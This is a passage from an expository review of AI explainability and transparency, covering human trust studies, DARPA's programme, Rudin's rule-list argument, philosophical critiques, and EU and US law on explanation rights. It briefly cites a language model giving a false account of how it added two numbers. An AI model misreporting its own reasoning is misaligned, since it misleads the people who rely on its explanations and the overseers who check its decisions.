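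Schilke and Reimann found that rewording the disclosure did not prevent the loss of trust, and neither did making it mandatory or voluntary. The loss was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate, but it did not disappear. Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss to a sense that using AI for such work is not quite legitimate. Staying silent is also risky, since their findings suggest that trust falls even further when undisclosed AI use is discovered.

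This evidence does not show that a lender would lose trust by publishing how its scoring model works. The professor's students learned that AI had graded them, but not what it had looked for or how often it was wrong. In Kizilcec's study, explaining the grading procedure increased trust among learners whose grades had disappointed them.

### Experts, high stakes and long use

Most of these participants were not experts. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose laypeople deliberately and say that data scientists or doctors might behave differently. Palod and colleagues wanted people who could follow an explanation but not solve the problem themselves. An experienced loan officer may notice an omission that a layperson would miss, or may be confident enough to ignore good advice. Campagner (2026) reports on four medical studies in which 330 clinicians made 15,000 decisions. Agreement with the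 AI reached 81%, and the clinicians varied in how appropriately they relied on it. Some of the bias came from trusting the AI too readily and some from sticking to a first judgment. These results show how experts respond to AI advice, but not what explanations add.

The stakes were also low. A wrong judgment cost Palod and colleagues' participants 25 cents, and the people pricing apartments were paid the same however badly they did. A doctor who could harm a patient might read more carefully, or might have less time to read. Course grades mattered to the students in Kizilcec's study, but it measured their attitudes, not their decisions. *Do people appropriately rely on AI advice* (2026), a review of recent research, argues that the field largely overlooks realistic decision-making.

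Most of the online tasks took less than half an hour. Bansal and colleagues told people after each review whether they had been right, which gave them some chance to learn how the AI tended to perform, but only over 50 reviews. A loan officer who reads explanations every day for a year might learn where the model tends to go wrong, or might stop reading the explanations.

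## Why explanation is proposed as a remedy for opacity, and the objections

Researchers turned to explanation because the obvious alternatives seemed inadequate. Publishing a complex model does not make people understand it, and replacing it with a simple one might lead to worse decisions. The argument has four premises:

1. People affected by a decision, and people who have to answer for it, need reasons for it.
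2. Disclosing a complex model does not give them those reasons.
3. Using a simpler model instead may reduce accuracy.
4. A selective account of an output can supply the reasons while the model stays complex.

An organisation that accepts all four premises should keep its complex model and explain the outputs. The lender, for instance, would score applications with a network and tell the refused applicant that an average debt would have raised the score from 35 to 50. Critics have attacked every premise, and some think people can often rely on AI without any explanation.

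### DARPA's programme

The best-known version of the argument comes from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. In May 2017 it launched a four-year programme on explainable AI. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes the people the programme was meant to help. One is an intelligence analyst who gets recommendations from software that searches huge collections of data. The software often raises false alarms, and the analyst has to decide which findings to report.

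Early AI systems applied logical rules and could print a trace of their steps. Users needed more than this trace to understand the systems, which also handled real-world complexity badly. Later models learned from data and performed much better but were opaque. Gunning and Aha wrote that there seemed to be an "inherent tension" between performance and explainability. Their graph shows deep learning as the most accurate and least explainable technique, and decision trees as the least accurate and most explainable. They call the graph notional, so it illustrates the idea but is not evidence for it.

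DARPA chose the word "explainable" over alternatives such as "interpretable" and "transparent" because it wanted to make systems understandable through effective explanations and to draw on the psychology of explanation. It funded eleven teams to build systems and a twelfth to study what people need from an explanation. The teams building systems could train deep networks to learn features that people can name, build models with a readable structure, or treat a model as a black box and infer an approximate explanation from its behaviour, as LIME does. The programme therefore included inherently interpretable models from the start, although many people now associate explainable AI with post-hoc methods.

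The programme judged explanations by their effect on users. Its evaluation plan compared people who received full explanations, partial explanations or none, and people who used a leading system that could not produce explanations. The teams were to measure users' satisfaction, understanding and performance, and whether they trusted the system when they should. In later experiments by other researchers, explanations improved people's decisions only slightly on average.

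### Explanation as communication

The sociologist Elena Esposito gives a more theoretical defence of explaining a model without revealing its internal workings. *Does Explainability Require Transparency?* (Esposito, 2023) starts from Niklas Luhmann's theory of communication, in which listeners construct their own understanding from what a speaker says rather than receiving the speaker's thoughts. When a colleague explains a decision, the listener learns nothing about the colleague's neurons and does not need to. The explanation succeeds if the listener understands enough to respond, object or ask for more.

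Esposito thinks machines can provide explanations in the same way, by responding to each person's request in terms that person can use. Because the explanation comes after the output, it need not make the model less accurate. She therefore rejects the choice the writer David Weinberger described between unexplained AI and AI that is "artificially stupid" enough for people to follow.

Esposito's standard is too weak for some purposes. She accepts that an explanation will usually contain different information from what the machine used. Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of how it added 36 and 59 would count as a success by her standard, because people could follow it and object to it. A loan applicant who is falsely told that a debt caused the refusal may pay it off and be refused again. Esposito wants explanations to give people enough control to contest a result, which requires them to be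 faithful at least about whatever the recipient will act on.

She concedes that a successful explanation does not guarantee that people will use the output well or that the consequences will be good.

### Whether people need reasons

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, argues that people often want interpretability only as a means to another end, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination, and that they can often pursue that end directly. A lender can check for discrimination by comparing the model's error rates across groups, without knowing how it produced any single score. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, similarly ties the problem of opacity in medical AI to two purposes, which are ensuring that a model works outside the setting where it was trained and helping clinicians and machines make good decisions together. A hospital can check the first by testing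 the model on another hospital's patients.

Comparing error rates works well for questions about many cases, but it does not tell an individual applicant why they were refused. Krishnan's approach would be to ask why the applicant wants to know. A second review by a person might serve just as well if the applicant wants a mistake corrected, but an applicant who wants to know what to change before applying again needs at least a counterfactual.

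London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that opaque decisions are already common in medicine. When doctors know little about the causes involved, verifying that a treatment works can matter more than explaining how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, describes how drug regulators manage without a full causal account. They require clinical trials, approve drugs in phases, make companies disclose information, and monitor drugs after they go on sale. Compensation schemes also exist. Regulators could treat opaque AI models in much the same way.

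Durán and Formanek argue that people may believe results they cannot check if the process that produces them is reliable. This argument belongs to a theory called computational reliabilism. In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) divides the evidence of reliability into three types: the system's technical performance, the scientific practice behind it, and the social process through which researchers come to regard it as reliable.

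Durán uses a disturbing example to show why performance is not enough. In 2016 the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to classify people as criminals or non-criminals from their faces. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure, which means it would rate a randomly chosen criminal's photograph as more criminal than a randomly chosen non-criminal's about 95% of the time. When they assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the original result was not just memorisation.

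An explanation could make this system more convincing. Someone who traced an output to the curve of a suspect's mouth would seem to have a reason to believe the suspect was a criminal. The system fails under Durán's theory because a high accuracy score is weak evidence of scientific merit. Developers can also produce a high score by selecting the data and adjusting the settings.

Durán's approach reduces the need for explanation but requires more disclosure, because reaching that verdict requires somebody to know where the photographs came from, what the labels meant and how the developers chose the settings.

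*Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Vallor and Wu, 2020) argues that when using a model needs moral justification, a reliable process is insufficient, and people must build sound human procedures around the outputs. For example, a lender that judges 95% of applicants correctly still has obligations to the 5% it misjudges. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) adds that even accurate decisions look arbitrary to people who cannot tell why they were made, and that these people may then stop accepting the institution's authority.

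Where it is impossible to explain every output, Abiri would accept an organisation publishing stable principles about what its system will and will not do, sending short letters of reasons for important decisions, and giving people a predictable way to challenge a result. The letters are the weak part of this proposal, because if nobody knows why the model produced a score of 35, the lender can only report what an explanation method found or restate its general policy. A second review avoids this problem because the reviewer can decide the case again for their own reasons.

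How much people need an explanation also depends on what else they can see. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) imagine an opaque system that flags an unarmed person as a threat. A guard who checks the video can see that there is no weapon and doesn't need to know why the system made the mistake. If the same system controls an autonomous weapon, there may be nobody to check. Wood and Rebera would train people's judgment instead of relying on explanations from machines, though they warn that judgment is a limited resource. In a 2025 review of the medical debate, Blackman similarly finds the case against black boxes that act autonomously compelling, but does not extend it to all medical AI that lacks an explanation.

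A bank clerk is in a harder position than the guard because no video shows whether an applicant will repay. The clerk can check the income and debt figures, but must either trust the prediction or find out what it depended on.

### Whether disclosure can supply reasons

Disclosing a large network's weights doesn't supply reasons, but organisations can disclose much more than weights. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2019), in *Transparency As Design Publicity*, propose explaining an algorithm as a product designed for a purpose. The organisation would disclose the system's goals and a measure of how well it achieves them. Loi and colleagues prefer this to post-hoc explanations of single decisions, which they think can mislead the public about the values built into a model.

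Suppose the lender discloses that it built its model to minimise defaults and gave no weight to how much an applicant would benefit from a loan. That is a reason for the lender's practice that people can dispute, and they could not have learned it from the Shapley shares, which only divide a given score among the inputs. But it doesn't tell the applicant why the score was 35. Disclosure can therefore supply reasons for building and using a complex system, even when it cannot supply them for a particular output.

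### Rudin and the accuracy trade-off

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects to keeping the complex model. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She criticises DARPA's graph of this supposed conflict for having no data behind it and no units on its axes, and asks whether it is fair to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep learning model from 2018.

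Her claim is strongest for structured data, meaning tables whose columns stand for something, such as age or income. With good columns, she writes, complex and simple models often perform about equally well. She once worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using data that included accounting records dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the results improved accuracy more, because the team could then correct the data and discard false assumptions.

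Rudin's main example is COMPAS, the criminal risk score, which uses more than 130 factors. She compares it with a model that an algorithm called CORELS learned from data on people in Broward County, Florida. The model applies the first line that fits:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. If the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
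3. If the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Broward County data, this list had similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions to COMPAS. It is also harder to fill in wrongly. If 1% of entries are wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73). Similar accuracy does not make the list fair. It predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man, including those with no record, and many people would object to that rule, but they can see what it is.

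CORELS looks for the model *f* that minimises

error(*f*) + *λ* × size(*f*)

where error(*f*) is the fraction of training cases the model gets wrong, size(*f*) is the number of rules, and *λ* is the price of each rule. If *λ* is 0.01, an extra rule has to remove at least one percentage point of error to be worth including. Finding the best list is hard in general, although CORELS took less than a minute on the Broward County data. Rudin accepts that interpretable models can require more computing and more expert work, and argues that high-stakes decisions justify the expense.

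Under the formula, a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy can still be real. Suppose that 100 further rules would each reduce error by a tenth of a percentage point. If the penalty for adding a rule is larger than that, none of them is added, and the short list gives up ten percentage points of accuracy that a complex model might keep. In Rudin's experience, this rarely happens with well-prepared tables. Whether it happens depends on the dataset, and the only way to find out is to build both kinds of model.

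Her policy proposals would make organisations do so. One would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The lender would have trouble with either rule, because it would need a good reason to use thousands of weights to score people on income and debt alone. *How transparency changed over time*, a post on the Alignment Forum, cites a 2018 competition to predict credit risk as a case where a simple algorithm did as well as more complicated ones.

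### Beyond tables

Rudin's argument becomes less definite as the data becomes less like a table. She says developers can build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, but she defines an interpretable model broadly, as one whose form is constrained so that it is useful to someone or respects knowledge of the subject. A lender, for example, could constrain a large network so that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score. This would rule out some absurd results and make counterfactuals about income more dependable, but people still couldn't understand the network by reading it.

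Rudin's argument is even harder to apply to language models. Their input can be any text, not columns with fixed meanings, and nobody has found a short list of rules that can summarise a letter or answer an open question. *How transparency changed over time* notes that people can work through a model in their heads only when it is simple and has few inputs. AI agents can now write some networks' weights in interpretable steps, which may eventually make Rudin's argument apply more widely. For now, a developer who wants the abilities of a large language model has to accept a model that people cannot read directly.

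Her proposals would still apply to how organisations use language models. They forbid a black box only where an equally good interpretable model exists for the task. A lender could still use a language model to extract an applicant's figures, but would have to justify letting it make the decision if a rule list could make it just as well.

Because language models have no readable alternative, explanations of them are more desirable, but no more accurate. Sarkar, in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, suggests that explanation may never catch up with the size of models, and that people may have to accept not having an explanation for every prediction. Sarkar finds this less worrying than it sounds, because models and explanations can be useful even when both are wrong.

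### Whether an approximate account is good enough

Rudin also argues that any explanation simpler than the black box it explains must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that matched everything the black box computes would be equivalent to it, and people could use the explanation instead. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the person who receives it cannot tell whether it is wrong in their case.

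Even an explanation that always matches the model's predictions could give the wrong reasons for them. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. Because race is correlated with both in the data, a second model could use race to imitate the predictions quite well, and the first model would then seem to rely on race too. Rudin thinks ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores and concluded that they depended on race. Her objection does not affect ProPublica's finding about unequal error rates, which came from comparing scores with outcomes.

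The argument that explanations must be wrong applies to simplified copies of a whole model, but not to every statement about one output. "With an average debt, your score would have been 50" is exactly true of the lender's network and much shorter than a full description of it. Short explanations can therefore be true, though people often need to know more about the model before they can safely generalise from them.

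*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies to the critics that even approximate explanations can improve doctors' working understanding of a black box, make doctors and AI more accurate together, and help doctors justify their decisions. The claim about accuracy is doubtful as a general rule, because the average gains in experiments are small. The claim about understanding is stronger, at least when people can test what they learn. Rudin herself grants that an explanation could have exposed a network that relied on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicated the type of machine and not the patient's condition. A developer who sees that word highlighted can remove it and run the network again, but a patient who receives the same explanation can only decide whether to believe it.

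### Human and machine standards

People rarely have this kind of access to one another's minds either. Zerilli and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics hold AI to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. A loan officer may form an opinion in the first few seconds, partly from an applicant's clothes, and later sincerely explain a refusal by saying that the applicant's debts were too high. People normally accept a few sentences about what the officer believed and wanted to achieve, without asking to inspect the officer's brain.

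Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of AI should aim for the same level. They support transparency and favour some right to an explanation, but they worry that requiring access to a system's internals would keep accurate models out of fields where they could do a lot of good. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli adds that an explanation in terms of reasons will often be enough to judge whether a decision was justified, provided it tracks how the system behaves, but that some cases need a deeper explanation.

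Other philosophers defend the double standard. They give the example of the Boeing 737 Max that crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor sent a false reading to the flight-control software, which pushed the nose down. In terms of reasons, the software "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. That account is accurate but nearly useless, because the fault was a design that allowed a single bad sensor to have this effect. Investigators had to study the design to find this fault, which engineers could then correct.

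Engineers can examine and redesign software far more easily than anyone can examine or redesign a brain, so they are more responsible for how it works. This may justify holding machines to a higher standard of explanation than people. Defenders of the higher standard accept that the drawbacks of meeting it can sometimes outweigh the benefits. They also doubt that every model has reasons to report. A network may classify a photograph using a combination of pixel values that matches no human concept, and anyone who described this process in terms of beliefs would be making those beliefs up.

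Giving a reason can also influence how a person decides later cases. A loan officer who says she refused an applicant because of debts is under some pressure to treat the next applicant the same way, and her colleagues can hold her to it. A post-hoc explanation that debt lowered an applicant's score has no such effect on the network. Wachter and colleagues proposed a promise to approve applicants who meet the terms of their counterfactual, which would create a similar commitment.

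Zerilli and colleagues are right that it is odd to reject a model for lacking something no human official has. But comparing models with officials only supports explanations that are as dependable as a good official's reasons, and a lender has to show that its explanations meet that standard.

### Explanation in place of disclosure

A company can offer explanations and call itself transparent while keeping its system secret. Some European legal scholars object that debates about AI already commonly substitute explanation for disclosure. They distinguish disclosure, which lets people examine documents, data or code for themselves, from communication, in which the holder of the information describes it to them and decides what to include. The scholars compare this to the European Central Bank, which resisted giving access to raw information and argued that transparency also meant structuring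 information so the public could understand it.

AI gives whoever explains a decision even more freedom, since different methods or settings can produce different explanations of the same loan refusal. The lender has an interest in which one the applicant sees. If outsiders can't examine the model, they can't tell whether a convenient explanation is also faithful. Once people accept explanations as a form of transparency, the company also has less reason to disclose anything else.

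The usual objection to disclosing a model is that most people would not understand it. Some scholars answer that journalists, researchers and regulators often would, and that they can raise the alarm on behalf of others. In the Netherlands, tax authorities used a learning algorithm to assess childcare benefits, and it disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Wrongly accused families went bankrupt, and thousands of children went into foster care. Officials told people who challenged the system that they could not access its inputs, and reportedly justified decisions by saying that the algorithm had made them. A better-written explanation from the same officials would not have helped much, because they did not have the information either.

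Esposito's theory does not resolve this objection well, because if an explanation succeeds whenever the recipient can make sense of it, a skilful cover story succeeds too. But the objection applies to explanations that nobody checks, and checking does not always require publication. An auditor bound to secrecy can run the lender's model and see whether the stated counterfactuals hold, and cryptographic proofs like those of Yadav and colleagues can check part of this. The scholars themselves value accessible explanations, and want disclosure so that these can be verified. They go further when the buyer is a public authority, and would require suppliers of high-risk systems to give up trade-secret protection as a condition of sale.

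### Matching the remedy to the source

Secrecy, technical illiteracy and complexity each stop people from understanding a system, but they call for different remedies.

| Source of opacity | Remedy | A mistaken remedy | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Disclosure, to the public or to an auditor | Explanation alone | The organisation that keeps the secret also controls the account of it |
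| Technical illiteracy | Education, or an intermediary who can read the material | More technical disclosure | People receive more files that they cannot use |
| Complexity | Explanation that someone can test, or a simpler model | Publishing the weights | Outsiders end up as puzzled as the developers |

COMPAS is opaque because its formula is secret, not necessarily because it is complex. According to Rudin, its documentation suggests that experts designed it by hand and that people could read it if it were public. Without the formula, journalists and researchers had to fit approximate models to its scores, as they would for a model too complex to read, and then argued about whether those models revealed anything about the original. Publishing the formula would have shown directly whether race was one of its inputs.

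The opposite mistake is to treat complexity as if it were secrecy. A lender's developers still cannot explain why the score was 35 after the lender publishes its network's weights, even though it may then appear to have nothing to hide.

People can easily mistake a system they lack the technical skill to read for one that is too complex to understand. Suppose the lender uses the five-line rule list but publishes it only as computer code. An applicant who cannot read code might receive a set of Shapley shares, even though a plain-English translation of the list would be shorter and completely faithful. A consumer group could translate the list for all applicants, which would be quicker than teaching them to program.

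Many real systems need several remedies at once. A lender with a secret, complex neural network could give an auditor the model and data, give applicants counterfactuals in plain language, and let the auditor test whether those counterfactuals are true. These measures would not reveal what someone might one day infer from the applicants' records, a problem Müller calls deep opacity.

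## How law and standards separate the terms

In the European Union, someone refused by an automated system can demand an explanation of the decision. Most other AI rules require companies to disclose information, often to a regulator or a business customer rather than to the person affected. Legislators and standards bodies call nearly all of this "transparency", so the word alone doesn't show which property a rule requires.

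The right to an explanation comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes without human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may still make them if a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Where it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15 lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

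For years, lawyers disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The GDPR's preamble mentions such a right, but Article 22 does not. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in 2017 that the GDPR gave people no right to have a particular decision explained. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled the question in February 2025 in a case about a phone contract.

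### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (CJEU, 2025), a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract for €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet, which sells credit assessments, had scored her automatically and found her not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that it did not have to tell her more because of a trade secret. It had already given her a score and said that certain socio-demographic data about her had received "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand how the company had arrived at the score.

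That decision was final, but the company told CK nothing new. Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, still found that the company had done its duty. CK then went to the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to advise it on exactly what the company should hand over. The expert listed the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted CK to get a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

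The information CK received suggested that her credit standing was very good, but the actual profiling had led to her being refused. The Vienna court therefore had good reason to want the information checked. In 2022 it asked the CJEU what "meaningful information" meant, whether CK had to be able to verify it, and how to handle trade secrets.

### What counts as meaningful information

The CJEU held that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result, because the right to contest a decision would not fully protect people who could not understand the reasons for it. The court also compared translations of the GDPR. The required information is described as useful in Dutch and Portuguese, relevant in Romanian, and important in Spanish and Polish, while the English "meaningful" can refer to both clarity and value. The court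 treated these meanings as complementary.

To meet this standard, a company has to describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the person must understand how the company used the data. Those words are missing from the corresponding paragraph of the English judgment, but it would be hard to explain the procedure without covering that too. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step doesn't meet the standard, because neither is concise and intelligible, and the company must still give an adequate explanation when the process is complex. The judges suggested that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

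The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. A clear and plausible account of some other procedure would not satisfy it, and the CJEU told Dun & Bradstreet to explain how it had reached the result of the actual profiling. But the judges did not adopt the expert's list, and the judgment gives CK no direct way to test the explanation. She can check that her personal data are correct, but that is a separate right.

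A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's personal data must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the CJEU ruled that the GDPR doesn't allow such a general exclusion. Giving the material to an authority or court resembles disclosure to an auditor bound to secrecy. It also lets someone outside the company compare the explanation with the model, if the authority has the staff.

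The CJEU interprets EU law and left the Vienna court to decide the dispute. In March 2025 the Austrian data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025) wrote to the trade association for financial service providers about the judgment.

### The ruling and the refused loan

Suppose the lender's software refuses every application that scores below 50, without an employee looking at it. The applicant who scored 35 asks for the logic involved, and the lender considers several replies.

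| Reply | Would it be enough? |
|---|---|
| The network's weights | No, because this is a complex formula |
| A record of every calculation behind the 35 | No, because it is neither concise nor intelligible |
| "We gave your income and debt equal weighting" | Almost certainly not, since an Austrian court rejected nearly the same statement |
| "We used your income and debt. With an average debt, you would have scored 50 and we would have approved the loan" | Quite possibly, though a national court would decide |
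| "Our rules refuse anyone whose debts exceed half their income, and yours do", from a lender that uses the five-line rule list | Probably |

The first two replies would be full disclosure, and an auditor might welcome them, but they fail here because the applicant is owed an explanation. The third reply is short and readable, but it would mislead the applicant because the effect of debt in this network depends on income.

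The judgment doesn't specify an explanation method, so the lender would still have some freedom to choose a convenient one. But the lender could not mention income alone, because the applicant has to be able to understand which data was used. A lender that let a language model decide and forwarded the model's own explanation would take a bigger risk. If a manager's note had changed the decision and the explanation discussed only debt, the lender would not have described the procedure it applied. The judges did not consider language models, but it is hard to see how such an explanation could satisfy the judgment.

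The lender might try to avoid these duties by having a clerk approve each refusal, since Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. This is harder if the lender buys its scores from another company. The law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the CJEU held in the 2023 SCHUFA case that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. But if the lender produces its own score and a clerk seriously considers it alongside other evidence, the decision may fall outside Article 22.

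### Four articles of the AI Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) regulates AI more directly. It places most of its duties on providers, who develop systems or have them developed and put them on the market, and deployers, who use them. A lender that builds its own scoring model is both. The strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, including those for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. The Act's preamble describes transparency broadly, to include traceability, explainability, telling people that they are dealing with AI, and informing deployers about a system's limits. The articles set separate requirements for these things, for the benefit of different people.

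The European Commission's text of *Article 13* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers, such as banks, can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions covering the system's purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances that could create risks. The instructions have to describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output only "where applicable", which seems to leave room for systems that have no such ability. The article does not entitle the people a system assesses, such as loan applicants, to see these instructions.

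Article 50 is mostly about disclosing that AI is present. According to the European Commission's summary, providers must tell people when they are interacting directly with an AI system and put machine-readable marks on generated content. Deployers must tell people about deepfakes, emotion recognition and certain AI-written texts on matters of public interest. The Commission also published *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) in July. If the loan applicant talks to the lender's chatbot, the chatbot must be identified as AI. A model that scores applications in the background doesn't interact with anyone, but under Article 26 the lender must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them. The applicant doesn't learn from either disclosure what led to the 35.

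Article 53 applies to general-purpose models, such as large language models. Their providers must:

- keep technical documentation, including details of training and testing, for regulators who ask for it;
- inform businesses that build on the model about its capabilities and limitations;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

The first two duties don't apply to a model under a free and open-source licence if its weights, architecture and information about its use are public. The provider loses this exemption if the model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The exemption treats openness as a substitute for some documentation, but people may learn less from the files than from the documents, since weights don't come with an account of where the model fails. The exemption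 also doesn't require the training code or the detailed data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires, so a release could qualify without being open source under that definition.

Only Article 86 covers giving reasons to the person affected. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 86*, people can request "clear and meaningful explanations" from a deployer that has used an Annex III system, other than one for critical infrastructure, to make a decision about them. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer has to explain what role the AI played and the main elements of the decision. If an applicant scored 35, a lender might say that the score fell below 50 and that a clerk confirmed the refusal after checking the documents. It is unclear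 whether the lender must also explain how the model produced the 35, because "main elements of the decision" could refer to only the clerk's reasons.

Article 86 covers decisions in which a person takes part, while the GDPR may not. The preamble quoted alongside the European Union's *Article 86* describes decisions "based mainly upon" a system's output. But the right exists only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, and AlgoSoc argues that it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR right. The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which was due to apply from 20 November 2026, also provides such a right for consumer loans. Borrowers can ask for an explanation whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of their data, even if a clerk makes the final decision.

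In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the consumer organisation BEUC asks the EU to clarify the rules with guidelines that would make explanations useful to consumers and connect them to enforcement and redress.

### What the Digital Omnibus moved

In July 2026 the EU postponed parts of the Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). In the preamble, the EU blamed late technical standards and slow preparations by national governments for making compliance more burdensome than expected.

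| Article | Property demanded | Recipient | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Transparency, with some explainability | Deployers | 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses, 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products | 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
| 50 | Transparency about the presence of AI | People who encounter the system or its output | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but providers of generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add marks |
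| 53 | Transparency, with openness as a partial substitute | Regulators, businesses and the public | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| 86 | Explainability of a decision | The person affected | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but see below |

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), providers of general-purpose models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the high-risk uses with the later date of December 2027.

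The right in Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026, because the Omnibus didn't change its date. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify an Annex III system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. The most likely reading is that nobody can rely on the right before then, though a court could disagree.

The Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. An employer that installs a recruitment system in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore avoid both Article 13 and Article 86. It would still have to comply with the GDPR, which the Act leaves in force.

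### California and New York

American state laws on the most advanced AI models require a different kind of transparency. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier" models, which are defined by the amount of computing power used in training. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes its intended uses and the results of their risk assessments. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. Companies may redact published documents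 to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify the redactions.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements for safety frameworks but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Both laws deal with whether a company is managing dangers to the public, not with individual decisions such as refusing a loan. Neither requires a developer to explain an output to anyone, so a developer could comply fully with both without knowing why its model produced any particular answer.

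An American loan applicant's right to reasons comes from credit law. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as amended in 1976, requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit if the applicant asks. Under the implementing regulation, it is not enough to tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score. The lender would have to name the main factors behind the score of 35, such as income and debt, whatever kind of model it used. It would not have to publish the model or describe its training data.

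### Definitions at NIST and ISO

Standards bodies define the terms more carefully than legislators, but they disagree with one another. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations, in 2023. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly published ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, a technical report on testing AI systems, in 2020.

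| Term | NIST's framework | ISO/IEC report on testing |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | How far information about a system and its outputs is available to the people interacting with it | How accessible the algorithm and data are |
| Explainability | A representation of the mechanisms underlying the system's operation | How well someone understands how the system reached a given result |
| Interpretability | The meaning of an output in the context of the system's purpose | How well someone understands how the underlying technology works |

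NIST and the testing report both treat transparency as access to information, separate from understanding, but they define explainability and interpretability in nearly opposite ways. NIST associates explainability with how a system made a decision and interpretability with why. The testing report uses interpretability for how the technology works and explainability for the result, much as Ramachandram and colleagues do. If the lender's contract with a software company required an "interpretable" scoring model, the company might meet NIST's definition by explaining that a score of 35 indicates a high risk of default. To meet the testing report's definition, it would have to help people understand how the network works.

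The main ISO/IEC standard on AI terminology, ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), defines explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way that people can understand. A note adds that this answers the question "why?" without arguing that the system took the best course of action. Under the same standard, an organisation is transparent if it communicates its activities and decisions to the relevant people in an understandable way, and a system is transparent if appropriate information about it is available to them. More specialised documents followed in 2025. ISO/IEC 12792 classifies the information people may need about an AI system, and ISO/IEC TS 6254 describes approaches to explainability.

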